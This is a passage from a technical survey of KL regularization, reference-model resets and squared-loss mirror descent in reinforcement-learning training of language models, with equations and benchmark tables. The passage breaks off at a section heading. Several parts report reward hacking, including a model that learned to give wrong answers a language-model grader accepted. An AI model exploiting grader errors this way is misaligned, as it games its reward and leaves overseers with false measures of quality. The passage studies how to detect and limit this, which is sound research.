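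Yao and colleagues give a more general argument. For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation means that GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for a prompt with success rate $p$, instead of $p$ itself. The slope of this function varies with $p$, so any penalty inside the reward gets a different weight on each prompt. Their remedy, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), computes the normalized advantages from the original rewards and only then subtracts the penalty:

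$$A_t^{\text{FRPO}} = A^{\text{GRPO}} - \beta\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s.$$

This is K1-in-reward with the cost of later tokens intact and a consistent penalty strength. They measured the chance that at least one of 16 samples solves a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students:

| Model and test | No penalty | Loss-side penalty | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AIME 2024 | 25.8% | 27.2% | 27.0% |
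| 1.7B, AIME 2025 | 16.8% | 18.3% | 20.3% |
| 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.4% | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| 4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2% | 50.9% | 42.2% |
| 30B, AIME 2024 | 53.1% | 51.3% | 63.9% |
| 30B, AIME 2025 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 45.2% |

FRPO scored much higher on the largest model, where it also kept entropy higher and the policy closer to the reference. On the 4B model, the ordinary loss-side penalty did better on both tests. Using the correct gradient therefore does not reliably raise scores, even when it fits the stated objective better.

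### Correcting K3 in the loss

Developers can also repair K3 while keeping it in the loss. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed that GRPO includes an importance weight in its reward term but not in its KL term. The samples come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so an average over the current policy requires weighting each sample by $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$.

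The weight also repairs the gradient when the samples are fresh and $w$ equals 1. Its derivative is $w\,\nabla\log\pi$, which restores the missing score-function part:

$$\nabla(w\,\text{K3}) = w\,\big[(u - 1 - \log u) + (1 - u)\big]\nabla\log\pi = w\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\nabla\log\pi.$$

The terms in $u$ cancel, leaving the correct gradient for one token without the very large coefficients on rare tokens. For token A in the two-token example, the score-function part contributes 0.143 and the direct part 0.444, which add up to K1's value of 0.588 (after rounding). This works only if the code differentiates through $w$. The corrected penalty still omits the penalties on later tokens, because the weight applies only to the current token.

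Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 400 updates with corrected forward and reverse KL penalties, periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy. With a REINFORCE-style loss, forward KL ended at 59.1% on AIME 2024 and 48.3% on AIME 2025, and reverse KL at 57.1% and 50.7%. GRPO scored 37.5% and 33.5%. Their methods also used different clipping and prompt selection from GRPO, so the KL correction alone cannot explain the improvement. DAPO, a GRPO variant with the same prompt selection as their methods, reached 54.4% and 44.7%. The gap between forward and reverse KL was small and inconsistent, as theory predicts when resets keep the reference close to the policy.

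*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adopted the weighted estimator in December 2025. It reports that the uncorrected K3 gives unbounded weight to tokens that have become much less likely than under the reference, and that the resulting noisy updates accumulate, degrade later samples and destabilize training. The recipe multiplies K3 by the ratio of current to old probability. It also varies the penalty by domain, and the developers found that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. They trained the final model for thousands of updates, which is evidence that the correction works at scale. The report does not compare the corrected and uncorrected penalties, so it does not show how much the correction helps.

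The controlled comparisons used much shorter runs. Shah and colleagues trained for 150 to 350 updates, and Zhang and colleagues for 400. These runs are long enough to reveal a penalty that destabilizes training, but probably too short to show whether K3-in-loss keeps habits that reduce reward at the predicted floor, because it differs most from reverse KL after those habits have become rare. Tang and Munos expected the choice of divergence to matter more in long runs and left the question open.

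Many training runs probably still use the uncorrected form, since *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a practical guide, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation gets this wrong. The guide recommends K1-in-reward until libraries adopt the weighted K3, but Yao and colleagues' collapsed runs are a reason for caution with any algorithm that divides by the standard deviation. It also advises developers to record the estimator and its placement with each run. Without that information, readers cannot tell from a published $\beta$ whether the probability of a wrong answer should end at 4% or at 8 in a billion.

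## Choosing when to reset

Right after a reset, the policy and the reference model are identical and the penalty is zero, so the policy can move freely until the penalty builds up again. The timing of resets therefore affects the total distance from the base model as much as $\beta$ does. Some developers reset after a fixed number of updates, and some reset when the reward stops rising. Others update the reference gradually by setting it to an average of past policies.

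### Reset rules in use

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 updates (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The run lasted 10,400 updates, or 26 segments, with $\beta = 0.001$ and 512 responses per update. The first reinforcement learning stage of R1 used the same interval and $\beta$. The developers write that the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference over thousands of updates, and that resets balance room to explore against stability.

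In the exact theory, resets can add almost nothing at this $\beta$, because with a reward of 0 or 1, a single exact step already multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1000}$. R1-Zero's loss contained the K3 penalty, which keeps the probability of a wrong answer above a minimum, but for a one-token answer that minimum is only about a thousandth of the answer's probability under the base model. If resets helped R1-Zero, they probably did so by changing the path of training rather than its target.

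*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a fixed interval, with a reward that favors short reasoning. A policy that changes too fast under this reward learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. Refreshing the reference at intervals moves the anchor along with the policy while still preventing a single large drift.

NVIDIA's developers instead reset when the reward stalled during ProRL, a long training run. A curriculum can also set the timing. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually raises the share of reasoning a model must do in a new language, and adds a reset and a KL penalty once that share becomes large. Removing the two together lowered performance substantially, so the experiment does not show the reset's separate effect.

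For gradual resets, *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends keeping 99% of the reference's weights and mixing in 1% of the policy's, once every 10 policy updates. At that rate, an old policy's share of the reference halves about every 690 policy updates.

### Distance from the base model under each rule

We can compare the rules by assuming that training follows the natural gradient with learning rate $a$. Let $c$ be the exponent gained since the last reset. Each update adds $a$ through the reward and removes $a\beta c$ through the penalty, so after $R$ updates

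$$c \approx \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(1 - e^{-a\beta R}\big).$$

A long segment adds the full $1/\beta$ of an exact step. A short one ends before the penalty has much effect, so it adds only about $aR$, which does not depend on $\beta$. Very frequent resets are therefore almost the same as training without a penalty.

For a gradual reference that keeps a fraction $m$ of its weights at each update, Zhang and Ba derive an equation for the lag between policy and reference. In terms of exponents, the lag $\delta$ follows $\delta_{t+1} = (m - a\beta)\,\delta_t + a$. Setting $\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t$ gives the steady lag, and from it the policy's speed:

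$$\delta = \frac{a}{1-m+a\beta}, \qquad \text{speed} = a\,\frac{1-m}{1-m+a\beta}.$$

The policy's drift speed is zero only at $m = 1$, where the reference is fixed, but it can be low for smaller $m$. Fast averaging also limits the learning rate. Training in weight space is stable only if $a\beta$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix is below $1+m$, so the highest stable learning rate halves as $m$ goes from 1 to 0.

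The next table applies these formulas to a run of 2,000 updates with $a\beta = 0.01$. It assumes that the learned reward is normally distributed under the base model and scaled so that one exact step gives a KL of 2 nats. The KL is then proportional to the square of the exponent.

| Rule | Distance in exact steps | KL to base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 1.0 | 2 nats |
| Average, keeping 99% every 10 updates | 2.6 | 14 nats |
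| Reset every 400 updates | 4.9 | 48 nats |
| Reset when reward growth falls to 5% of its rate at the start of the segment | 6.6 | 86 nats |
| Reset every 50 updates | 15.7 | 495 nats |
| No penalty | 20 | 800 nats |

In every run with a penalty, the KL to the current reference stays at or below 2 nats. A developer who logs only that KL would not notice that one policy is 2 nats from the base model and another is 495 nats from it.

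When rewards are right-or-wrong, exact steps can move the model at most $\log(1/p)$ nats from the base model, however often the reference resets. With a learned reward, they move it toward the single top-scoring text, which can be hundreds of nats away from the base model.

### Summarization with and without resets

Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, comparing a fixed reference with one reset every 200 updates. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human judgment, labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. A smaller reward model trained on those labels supplied the reward for GRPO. The large model then judged how often the trained policy's summary beat a human-written one. Because the large model defines summary quality in this experiment, its judgments can distinguish real improvement from exploitation of the small model's errors.

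| Win rate over human summaries | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With $\beta$ tuned separately for each method, resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which already won more than 80% of comparisons. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia trained with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained without them.

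They also varied the interval in 1,500-update runs of Pythia 1B. Longer intervals gave a better trade-off between the large model's score and KL. They settled on 200 updates because 400 required too much computation.

### AlpacaFarm, where a fixed penalty sometimes wins

The results differed on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the outputs. Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm, $\gamma\|\nabla J\|^2$, from the objective. This favors policies whose reward hardly changes when the weights change a little.

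| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The 1.5B results come from three runs of the whole pipeline, each with a new starting model and a new reward model. The fixed reference did better in two runs (25.1% to 22.3% and 27.6% to 27.1%), and resets did better in the other (42.4% to 38.5%).

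Run length may explain part of this. The 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 updates, long enough for only two resets at an interval of 200. Resets also need a higher $\beta$ in each segment, so a short run with resets may end before it has moved as far as a run with a fixed reference and a weak penalty. Still, these results rule out a general recommendation to reset.

### Weakening the penalty on a schedule

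Resets might help only because they weaken the total penalty. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues kept the base model as the reference and lowered the penalty strength to $\beta/i$ in segment $i$. If every segment reaches the exact optimum of its penalized objective, this schedule and resets at strength $\beta$ produce the same policy at the end of each segment, $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{i r/\beta}$. With Pythia 1B on the summarization task, the schedule did notably better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as resets.

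The two methods approach their shared optimum differently. Take a policy with total exponent $c$ in segment $i$. Under the natural gradient, an update changes $c$ by

$$\text{resets: } a\,(i - \beta c), \qquad\qquad \text{schedule: } a\,\frac{i - \beta c}{i}.$$

Both changes are zero at $c = i/\beta$, but the schedule approaches this value $i$ times more slowly. In the fifth segment, it takes five times as many updates to reduce the distance to it by the same fraction.

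The schedule and the reset also affect earlier errors differently. Suppose gradient training has made correct formal answers rarer than the equal-reward rule predicts. Under the schedule, the penalty still pulls the ratio of formal to casual answers back toward the base model's, with strength $\beta/i$. After a reset, the new reference contains the shift, so the penalty pulls toward the shifted ratio instead.

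Resets and the schedule may also have had different optima in this experiment. Ackermann and colleagues added the penalty to the loss using the TRL library's standard estimate, which for GRPO is normally K3. Resets are not equivalent to a weaker $\beta$ when K3 is in the loss, so if they used K3, resets would have had a different optimum from the schedule as well as a different path.

Both problems limit what one can conclude from an optimum. The optimum predicts the outcome only if the code optimizes the stated objective and each segment of training ends close to its optimum. Even then, it concerns only the reward used in training. Ackermann and colleagues' two runs with matching targets reached similar rewards in training but clearly differed in true quality.

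### Trust Region DPO and earlier averaging methods

Resets have also helped some models trained without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's under the policy, minus the same log-ratio under the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) adds two kinds of reference update to DPO and calls the result Trust Region DPO. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps. A soft update mixes a share $w$ of the policy's weights into the reference at every step.

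With Pythia 2.8B and GPT-4 as the judge, the outcome depended strongly on the setting:

| Update | Dialogue: wins / losses against DPO | Summaries: wins / losses against DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, every 64 steps | 29.6% / 51.0% | 30.4% / 59.6% |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 39.8% / 36.8% | 47.4% / 42.0% |
| Soft, share 0.6 | 42.4% / 32.4% | 46.4% / 41.8% |
| Soft, share 0.8 | 39.2% / 41.6% | 19.0% / 75.4% |

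The poor results at 64 steps and at a share of 0.8 fit the idea that updating the reference too often cancels the penalty. But a soft update with a share of 0.6 did better than copying the policy every 64 steps, even though it keeps the reference only about one step behind the policy, while the copy can be up to 64 steps old. The age of the reference therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Good settings do not transfer well either. For Llama 3 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues used hard updates every 32 steps and a soft share of 0.8, close to the settings that failed with Pythia. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, the version built from the pretrained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 18.2% with DPO, 27.7% with hard updates and 27.3% with soft ones. The instruction-tuned version gained only 2 to 3 points.

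They also compared methods at equal KL from the starting model, using Pythia 2.8B on dialogue. Close to the starting model, ordinary DPO and the versions with reference updates scored about the same. As KL grew, DPO's quality fell earlier, and no value of $\beta$ let it match the other versions' best scores.

The idea of a slowly moving copy comes from deep Q-learning, where researchers use an averaged network to compute stable training targets. Elastic Reset (2023) brought averaging to language models. It keeps an average of the policy's recent weights, periodically replaces the policy with that average, and restarts the average from the initial model. This pulls the policy back toward the base model, whereas a reference reset lets it move further away. WARP (2024) used an averaged policy as the reference for the KL penalty.

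Zhang and Ba tested an averaged reference on reasoning tasks. With it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 52.8% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for GRPO with a fixed reference. On questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 31.2% to 34.8%, and a better KL estimator raised its score to about 42%. WARP scored only 10.6% on the search questions, but this is not good evidence against averaging because WARP penalizes the KL of the whole response instead of each token.

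### Three explanations for why resets help

Researchers disagree about the mechanism, and each explanation leads to a different rule for timing.

| Explanation | Would a weaker β work as well? | Would resets help with a perfect checker? | Best time to reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The penalty swamps the reward | Yes | Yes | When the reward stalls |
| Resets keep the best answers from becoming rare | No | Yes | When the segment is close to its exact step |
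| Flatter regions keep the reward model accurate | No | Little | Well after the reward stalls |

According to Ackermann and colleagues, ProRL's developers introduced resets because the KL penalty eventually outweighed the reward. An exact reverse KL penalty cannot do this, since it only balances the reward at the exact step, but K3-in-loss can because it pulls too hard on confident tokens. The gain from the weakening schedule suggests this mechanism is real. But neither the schedule nor any constant $\beta$ matched resets on the summarization task, so something else probably contributes.

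Huang and colleagues explain the benefit by coverage, which is how readily a policy produces a best-scoring response. They argue that resets keep gradient training near the exact mirror descent path, on which the best answers never become rarer. If so, resets should raise the chance that at least one of many samples is right, even when the checker makes no mistakes. In Zhang and Ba's mathematics runs, the averaged reference improved success within 16 samples as well as within one. This is encouraging, but the runs tested only gradual updates to the reference, on one small model.

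Ackermann and colleagues prefer the third explanation. If two similar responses receive very different scores, the reward model has probably made a mistake, since true quality rarely changes so abruptly. A policy on a narrow peak of the learned reward is therefore likely exploiting an error, and a policy on a flat part is safer. They prove a version of this for responses that vary continuously with Gaussian noise, which describes text poorly.

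The paper's measurements fit the argument better than its proof does. After each reset of Pythia 1B, the gradient norm jumped, and the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. The gradient norm fell only after that, along with the policy's sensitivity to random changes in its weights and the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries, so the next segment started with a more accurate reward model. On this account, a developer who resets as soon as the reward stalls loses most of the benefit.

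Gradient regularization tests the explanation more directly. The method computes the gradient $g_1$ of the loss, moves the weights by $\varepsilon g_1$, and computes a second gradient $g_2$ on the same responses. It then updates the original weights with $g_1 + \gamma\,(g_2 - g_1)/\varepsilon$. In a MATH run, the second gradient lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while sampling took 7.4 seconds. The benefit was largest when a language model graded answers to GSM8K problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 67.8% true accuracy with gradient regularization and 55.5% with a fixed KL penalty. With neither, it learned to produce wrong answers that the grader accepted, and its true accuracy ended at 1.9%.

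These results show that flatness protects against a fallible reward, but they don't show that flatness explains why resets work. If it did, resets should have helped more with less accurate reward models. On AlpacaFarm, resets instead beat the fixed penalty only with the most accurate of the three reward models and lost to it with the two weaker ones. In single-seed tests of Pythia 1B on summarization, gradient regularization reached at most 58.4%, well below the 78.1% for resets, although the training settings may have differed.

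DPO has no explicit reward model, so Gorbatovski and colleagues instead explain their gains by the shape of the loss. As $\Delta$ grows, the DPO loss flattens, and a decline in the probability of good responses becomes hard to reverse. A reset returns $\Delta$ to zero and restores the curvature. Ackermann and colleagues reply that training on the policy's own samples avoids this problem. In their summarization tests, hard updates changed DPO's win rate by between −1.4 and +1.8 points.

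A cleaner test would compare resets with the $\beta/i$ schedule using a reliable checker and K1-in-reward, train each segment to convergence, and measure success within many samples. If resets did better, that would favor the coverage explanation, since the reward would contain no errors to avoid. Until someone runs this test, the safest choice is a fixed interval long enough for the reward to level off and stay level for a while.

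### A procedure for each reset

1. **Keep the base model available.** Before each reset, measure the KL of whole responses to both the base model and the current reference. Afterward the second number should be zero and the first unchanged. Record the running total of $1/\beta$, along with the estimator and its placement.
2. **Save a checkpoint and test it on fixed prompts**, including some outside the training set. Log the trained reward, the score from a judge that plays no part in training, success within 1 and within 16 samples, response length, and the frequency of each disposition worth keeping. For right-or-wrong rewards, count dispositions separately among right and wrong answers.
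3. **Repeat the tests during the next segment**, once the reward has leveled off. A quick rise in reward and a jump in gradient norm just after the reset are normal. A gradient norm that keeps rising is a warning, since in Ackermann and colleagues' runs with a language model as grader it rose as the policy began to exploit the grader.
4. **Go back to the saved checkpoint if the reset has done harm.** Then lengthen the interval, or give a share $\alpha$ of the penalty to the base model, which limits the total exponent to $1/(\alpha\beta)$ however many resets follow.

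Several signs suggest that resets are moving the model away from behavior worth keeping. The trained reward may rise while the independent judge's score falls, or the success rate with one sample may rise while the rate with 16 falls. With right-or-wrong rewards, the KL to the base model may keep growing after the success rate on each prompt levels off, which means the policy is changing the proportions among equally rewarded answers. A disposition that shifts among right answers in one segment and further in the next needs the quickest response, because each reset adds the latest shift to the reference.

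## Building the moving reference into a squared loss

Some methods need no reset schedule, because the policy that generates each batch of responses is also the reference for that batch. They train the model by regression until its log-probabilities have changed by the amounts that the exact step prescribes. Moonshot AI trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 this way. The paper *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes the algorithm as a variant of online policy mirror descent.

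### From the exact step to a regression

Let $\pi_t$ be the policy that generates the batch. In logarithmic form, the exact step from $\pi_t$ is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = r(y) - b^*, \qquad b^* = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big].$$

The normalizer $b^*$ is the same for every response to a prompt. A policy that satisfies this equation for all responses is the exact step, so we can train toward it by minimizing the squared error:

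$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - r(y) + b^*\Big)^2\Big].$$

This loss needs no separate KL penalty. Its gradient for one response, divided by $2\beta$, is

$$-(r - b^*)\,\nabla\log\pi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}\Big)^2.$$

The first term is a policy gradient with $b^*$ as the baseline. The second is $\beta$ times the gradient of the K2 penalty on the complete response, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

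The loss needs no importance weights either, because the equation holds for every response, whichever policy generated it. Sampling from another policy changes how much each error counts, but not the policy at which all the errors are zero. (In weighted fine-tuning, the sampling policy is part of the target.) A run can therefore make many updates on one large batch. The Kimi Team also save time by reusing large parts of earlier responses. After each iteration they make the new policy the reference and reset the optimizer, because changing the reference changes the optimization problem.

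Huang and colleagues point out that two similar methods with a squared loss, A*-PO and SPO, keep a fixed reference in the log ratio.

### Three ways to handle the normalizer

The normalizer is an average over all possible responses, so training code cannot compute it exactly. One option is to estimate it from $G$ sampled responses as $\beta\log\frac1G\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}$. The estimate is too low on average, but the error shrinks as $G$ grows.

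The Kimi Team found that the mean reward of the samples also works well in practice. They justify using it by noting that $b^*$ approaches the expected reward as $\beta$ goes to infinity. According to Huang and colleagues, the trillion-parameter model in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* report also uses the mean reward.

REBEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the normalizer by comparing two responses to the same prompt. Subtracting one response's equation from the other's gives

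$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_t(y')} = r(y) - r(y'),$$

and the loss is the squared difference between the two sides. Its minimum is the exact step. If two responses have equal rewards, the right-hand side is zero, so the loss directly penalizes any change in their ratio. When success is rare, most pairs are of this kind. At a success rate of 1%, only about 2% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer.

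### The mean reward when success is rare

For right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate $p$, the mean reward is $p$ and the normalizer is $\beta\log(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta})$. In the earlier example, with $p = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, these are 0.20 and 0.41. Fully minimizing the mean-reward loss raises the success rate to 53%, compared with 65% for the exact step. The difference is much larger when $\beta$ is 0.05:

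| Success rate before | Mean reward | True normalizer | After the exact step | After minimizing the mean-reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.65 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.77 | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.85 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.92 | over 99.9% | 98.6% |

At 1%, the true normalizer gives right answers a target increase of $(1-0.77)/0.05 = 4.6$ in log-probability, a factor of 100, which takes them from 1% to nearly 100%. With the mean reward, the target increase is 19.8, a factor of about 400 million, which would require a probability far above one. The target for wrong answers is a decrease of only 0.2. No probability distribution meets both targets, so the minimum of the loss is a compromise between them. Wrong answers make up 99% of the samples, so their small target strongly influences the result.

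### The extra penalty

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, prove that the compromise is the exact optimum of another objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) - c\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - 1\Big)^2\Big].$$

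The χ² divergence averages squared relative changes in probability, so it penalizes a large increase in a rare response's probability much more than KL does. The coefficient $c$ depends on $\beta$ and the success rate $p$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $c$ approaches $p(1-p)/2$, so some regularization remains even when the KL penalty is almost gone.

This explains why the update is conservative when success is rare. If the success rate goes from $p$ to $q$, the χ² divergence is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, so for small $\beta$ the extra penalty is about $\tfrac12(q-p)^2$. Near $q = 1$, the reward grows at a rate of 1 and the penalty at a rate of $1-p$, so the net incentive to remove the last wrong answers is only $p$. Accordingly, Xu and colleagues find that the update multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by about $e^{-p/\beta}$, compared with about $e^{-1/\beta}/p$ for the exact step. The approximation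 requires $\beta$ to be much smaller than $p$. At $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, it would predict a success rate of 19% instead of 38%.

Huang and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of forward KL. For one prompt with mean reward $\bar r$, they split the squared loss with any baseline $b$ into two parts:

$$L_b(\pi) = \mathrm{MSE}(\pi) + \big(\bar r - b + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)\big)^2.$$

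The first part is the mean squared error after centering both the scaled log ratios and the rewards. It is zero only at the exact step and does not depend on the baseline. With $b = \bar r$, the second part is $\beta^2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)^2$, which pulls the policy back toward the reference. With the true normalizer, the second part is zero when the forward KL equals $(b^*-\bar r)/\beta$, or 15.2 nats in the 1% example, so it pushes the policy away from the reference until the KL reaches that value. REBEL's loss is just twice the first part.

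### Estimating the normalizer from few samples

The bias of the mean reward can be worth accepting because the sampled normalizer is very noisy on hard prompts. Suppose the success rate is 1%, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the model samples 16 responses. There is an 85% chance that none is right, and the estimated normalizer is then 0, while the true value is 0.77. If exactly one is right, the estimate for each wrong answer, computed from the other 15 responses, rises to 0.86, so the answer's target log ratio falls from 0 to −17. With the mean reward, it falls only to −1.3.

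Xu and colleagues show that the sampled normalizer becomes reliable once the number of samples exceeds roughly $1/p$. With fewer samples, the normalizer had much larger errors than the mean reward when success was rare, in simulations with $\beta = 0.05$ and success rates between 1% and 20%. They suggest adapting $\beta$ to each prompt's success rate but did not test this.

### Experiments with the mean-reward loss

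Xu and colleagues trained two models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B trained for 495 iterations and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, for 300. Each iteration sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates, so most updates used responses from an older policy. For comparison, they ran GRPO and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips probability ratios for whole responses. They also trained the 7B model with a policy gradient on fresh samples at every update. Scores are average accuracies over 32 attempts per problem:

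| Method | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 30B, AIME 2024 | 30B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.1% | 10.5% | 36.6% | 27.9% |
| GSPO | 15.5% | 12.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
| Policy gradient, fresh samples | 18.7% | 18.3% | – | – |
| Squared loss, mean reward | 19.7% | 19.5% | 50.8% | 37.2% |

The mean-reward runs in the table used $\beta = 0.005$ for the 7B model and 0.1 for the 30B model. Rewards were +1 and −1, so these values correspond to 0.0025 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The squared loss beat GRPO on both models, but on the 30B model its average was almost the same as GSPO's. On the 7B model, it matched the policy gradient with fresh samples and took less than a quarter of the time per token, because large batches make sampling more efficient. It was also more likely than the other methods to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Small differences in score mean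 little, since the 7B model scored 19.7%, 17.6% and 22.5% on AIME 2024 with $\beta$ at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which shows no clear trend.

GRPO and GSPO ran without a KL penalty and differ from the squared loss in several other ways, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the χ² term. A closer test is to replace the mean reward with the sampled normalizer, which made training highly unstable and could cause collapse even with a much larger $\beta$. Xu and colleagues also measured the largest decreases in log-probability within an iteration. These decreases were smaller with the mean reward and grew as accuracy improved, as their theory predicts.

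Still, the χ² term may not be the main reason for the stability. It describes the minimum of the loss, and the runs used each response for only one update, so they probably stopped far from that minimum. At the start of an iteration, the baseline affects only the noise in the gradient, not its average. With a success rate of 1%, the loss pushes down almost every sampled response with a strength of 0.77 if the baseline is 0.77, but only 0.01 if the baseline is the mean reward. Lower noise could therefore account for much of the difference in stability.

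### Bounds on gradient steps and samples

Huang and colleagues prove that all three methods can reach near-optimal reward at a cost that depends on the base model's coverage. Their proofs cover a simplified language model with frozen features, in which the reward is a linear function of those features. Let $C$ measure this coverage as the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best-scoring response, and let $\varepsilon$ be the allowed shortfall in expected reward. Leaving out logarithmic factors and constants for the scale and number of features, the upper bounds grow as follows:

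| Treatment of the normalizer | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | $C^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $C^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Estimate from samples | $C/\varepsilon^3$ | $C^{3/2}/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Paired responses (REBEL) | $C/\varepsilon^3$ | $C/\varepsilon^3$ |

Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound on the number of sampled responses by 1,000 for paired responses, about 3,200 for the mean reward and 10,000 for the sampled normalizer. The mean reward needs a $\beta$ that grows like $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ to keep its bias small, and this larger $\beta$ shortens the steps, so more iterations are required. The sampled normalizer can use a constant $\beta$ but needs about $1/\varepsilon$ extra responses per prompt.

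The mean reward's one advantage in this model is that its loss is convex in the weights, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The loss with the sampled normalizer is convex only near the reference. REBEL's loss is convex everywhere and has no bias, which makes it the best of the three in theory. Xu and colleagues did not test REBEL, so whether it would also train better in practice remains open.

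### How fast habits change early in training

The policy that minimizes the mean-reward loss multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor, so the equal-reward rule still holds. With right-or-wrong rewards, the policy stays on the exact path but doesn't move as far along it. Any disposition therefore shifts less, in proportion to the smaller gain in success.

Suppose the success rate is 1%, $\beta$ is 0.05, and a quarter of right answers and half of wrong answers are formal. The exact step lowers the overall share of formal answers from 50% to 25%. The mean-reward loss lowers it only to about 40%, because the success rate rises by 37 points instead of 99. If training fully minimizes the loss, a second iteration raises the success rate from 38% to 99.97%, so the delay is short. Real runs make only a few updates per batch, so they take many more iterations. Making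 few updates also makes the two methods more alike, because both start each batch with the same average gradient.

Habits that slightly lower the reward of right answers can last much longer. Suppose a habit appears in a few right answers and lowers their reward from 1 to 0.9. At $\beta = 0.05$, an exact step divides the odds of these answers against other right answers by 7.4, whatever the success rate. At the minimum of the mean-reward loss, the divisor is 1.13 when the success rate is 1%, 2.4 when it is 90%, and 6.3 when it is 99%. A mild preference in the reward, such as one for shorter solutions, therefore has little effect until the model solves the problem almost every time.

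The code can also introduce a bias that is not in the reward. Xu and colleagues divide each response's loss by its length. If the normalizer were exact, this would not move the minimum, because every error is zero there. When the mean reward is used instead, the minimum is a compromise between errors, and dividing by length gives longer responses less weight in it. In the 1% example, the probability of a right answer twice as long as the others would grow by only about half as large a factor, even though its reward is the same.

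## Running for a long time: what extended training shows

Small departures from the exact mirror descent path can add up over a long run. On that path, with right-or-wrong rewards, the success rate on a training prompt never falls, and correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to each other as in the base model, however long training lasts. Actual long runs stall, lose variety and sometimes lose accuracy.

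### NVIDIA's eight successive runs

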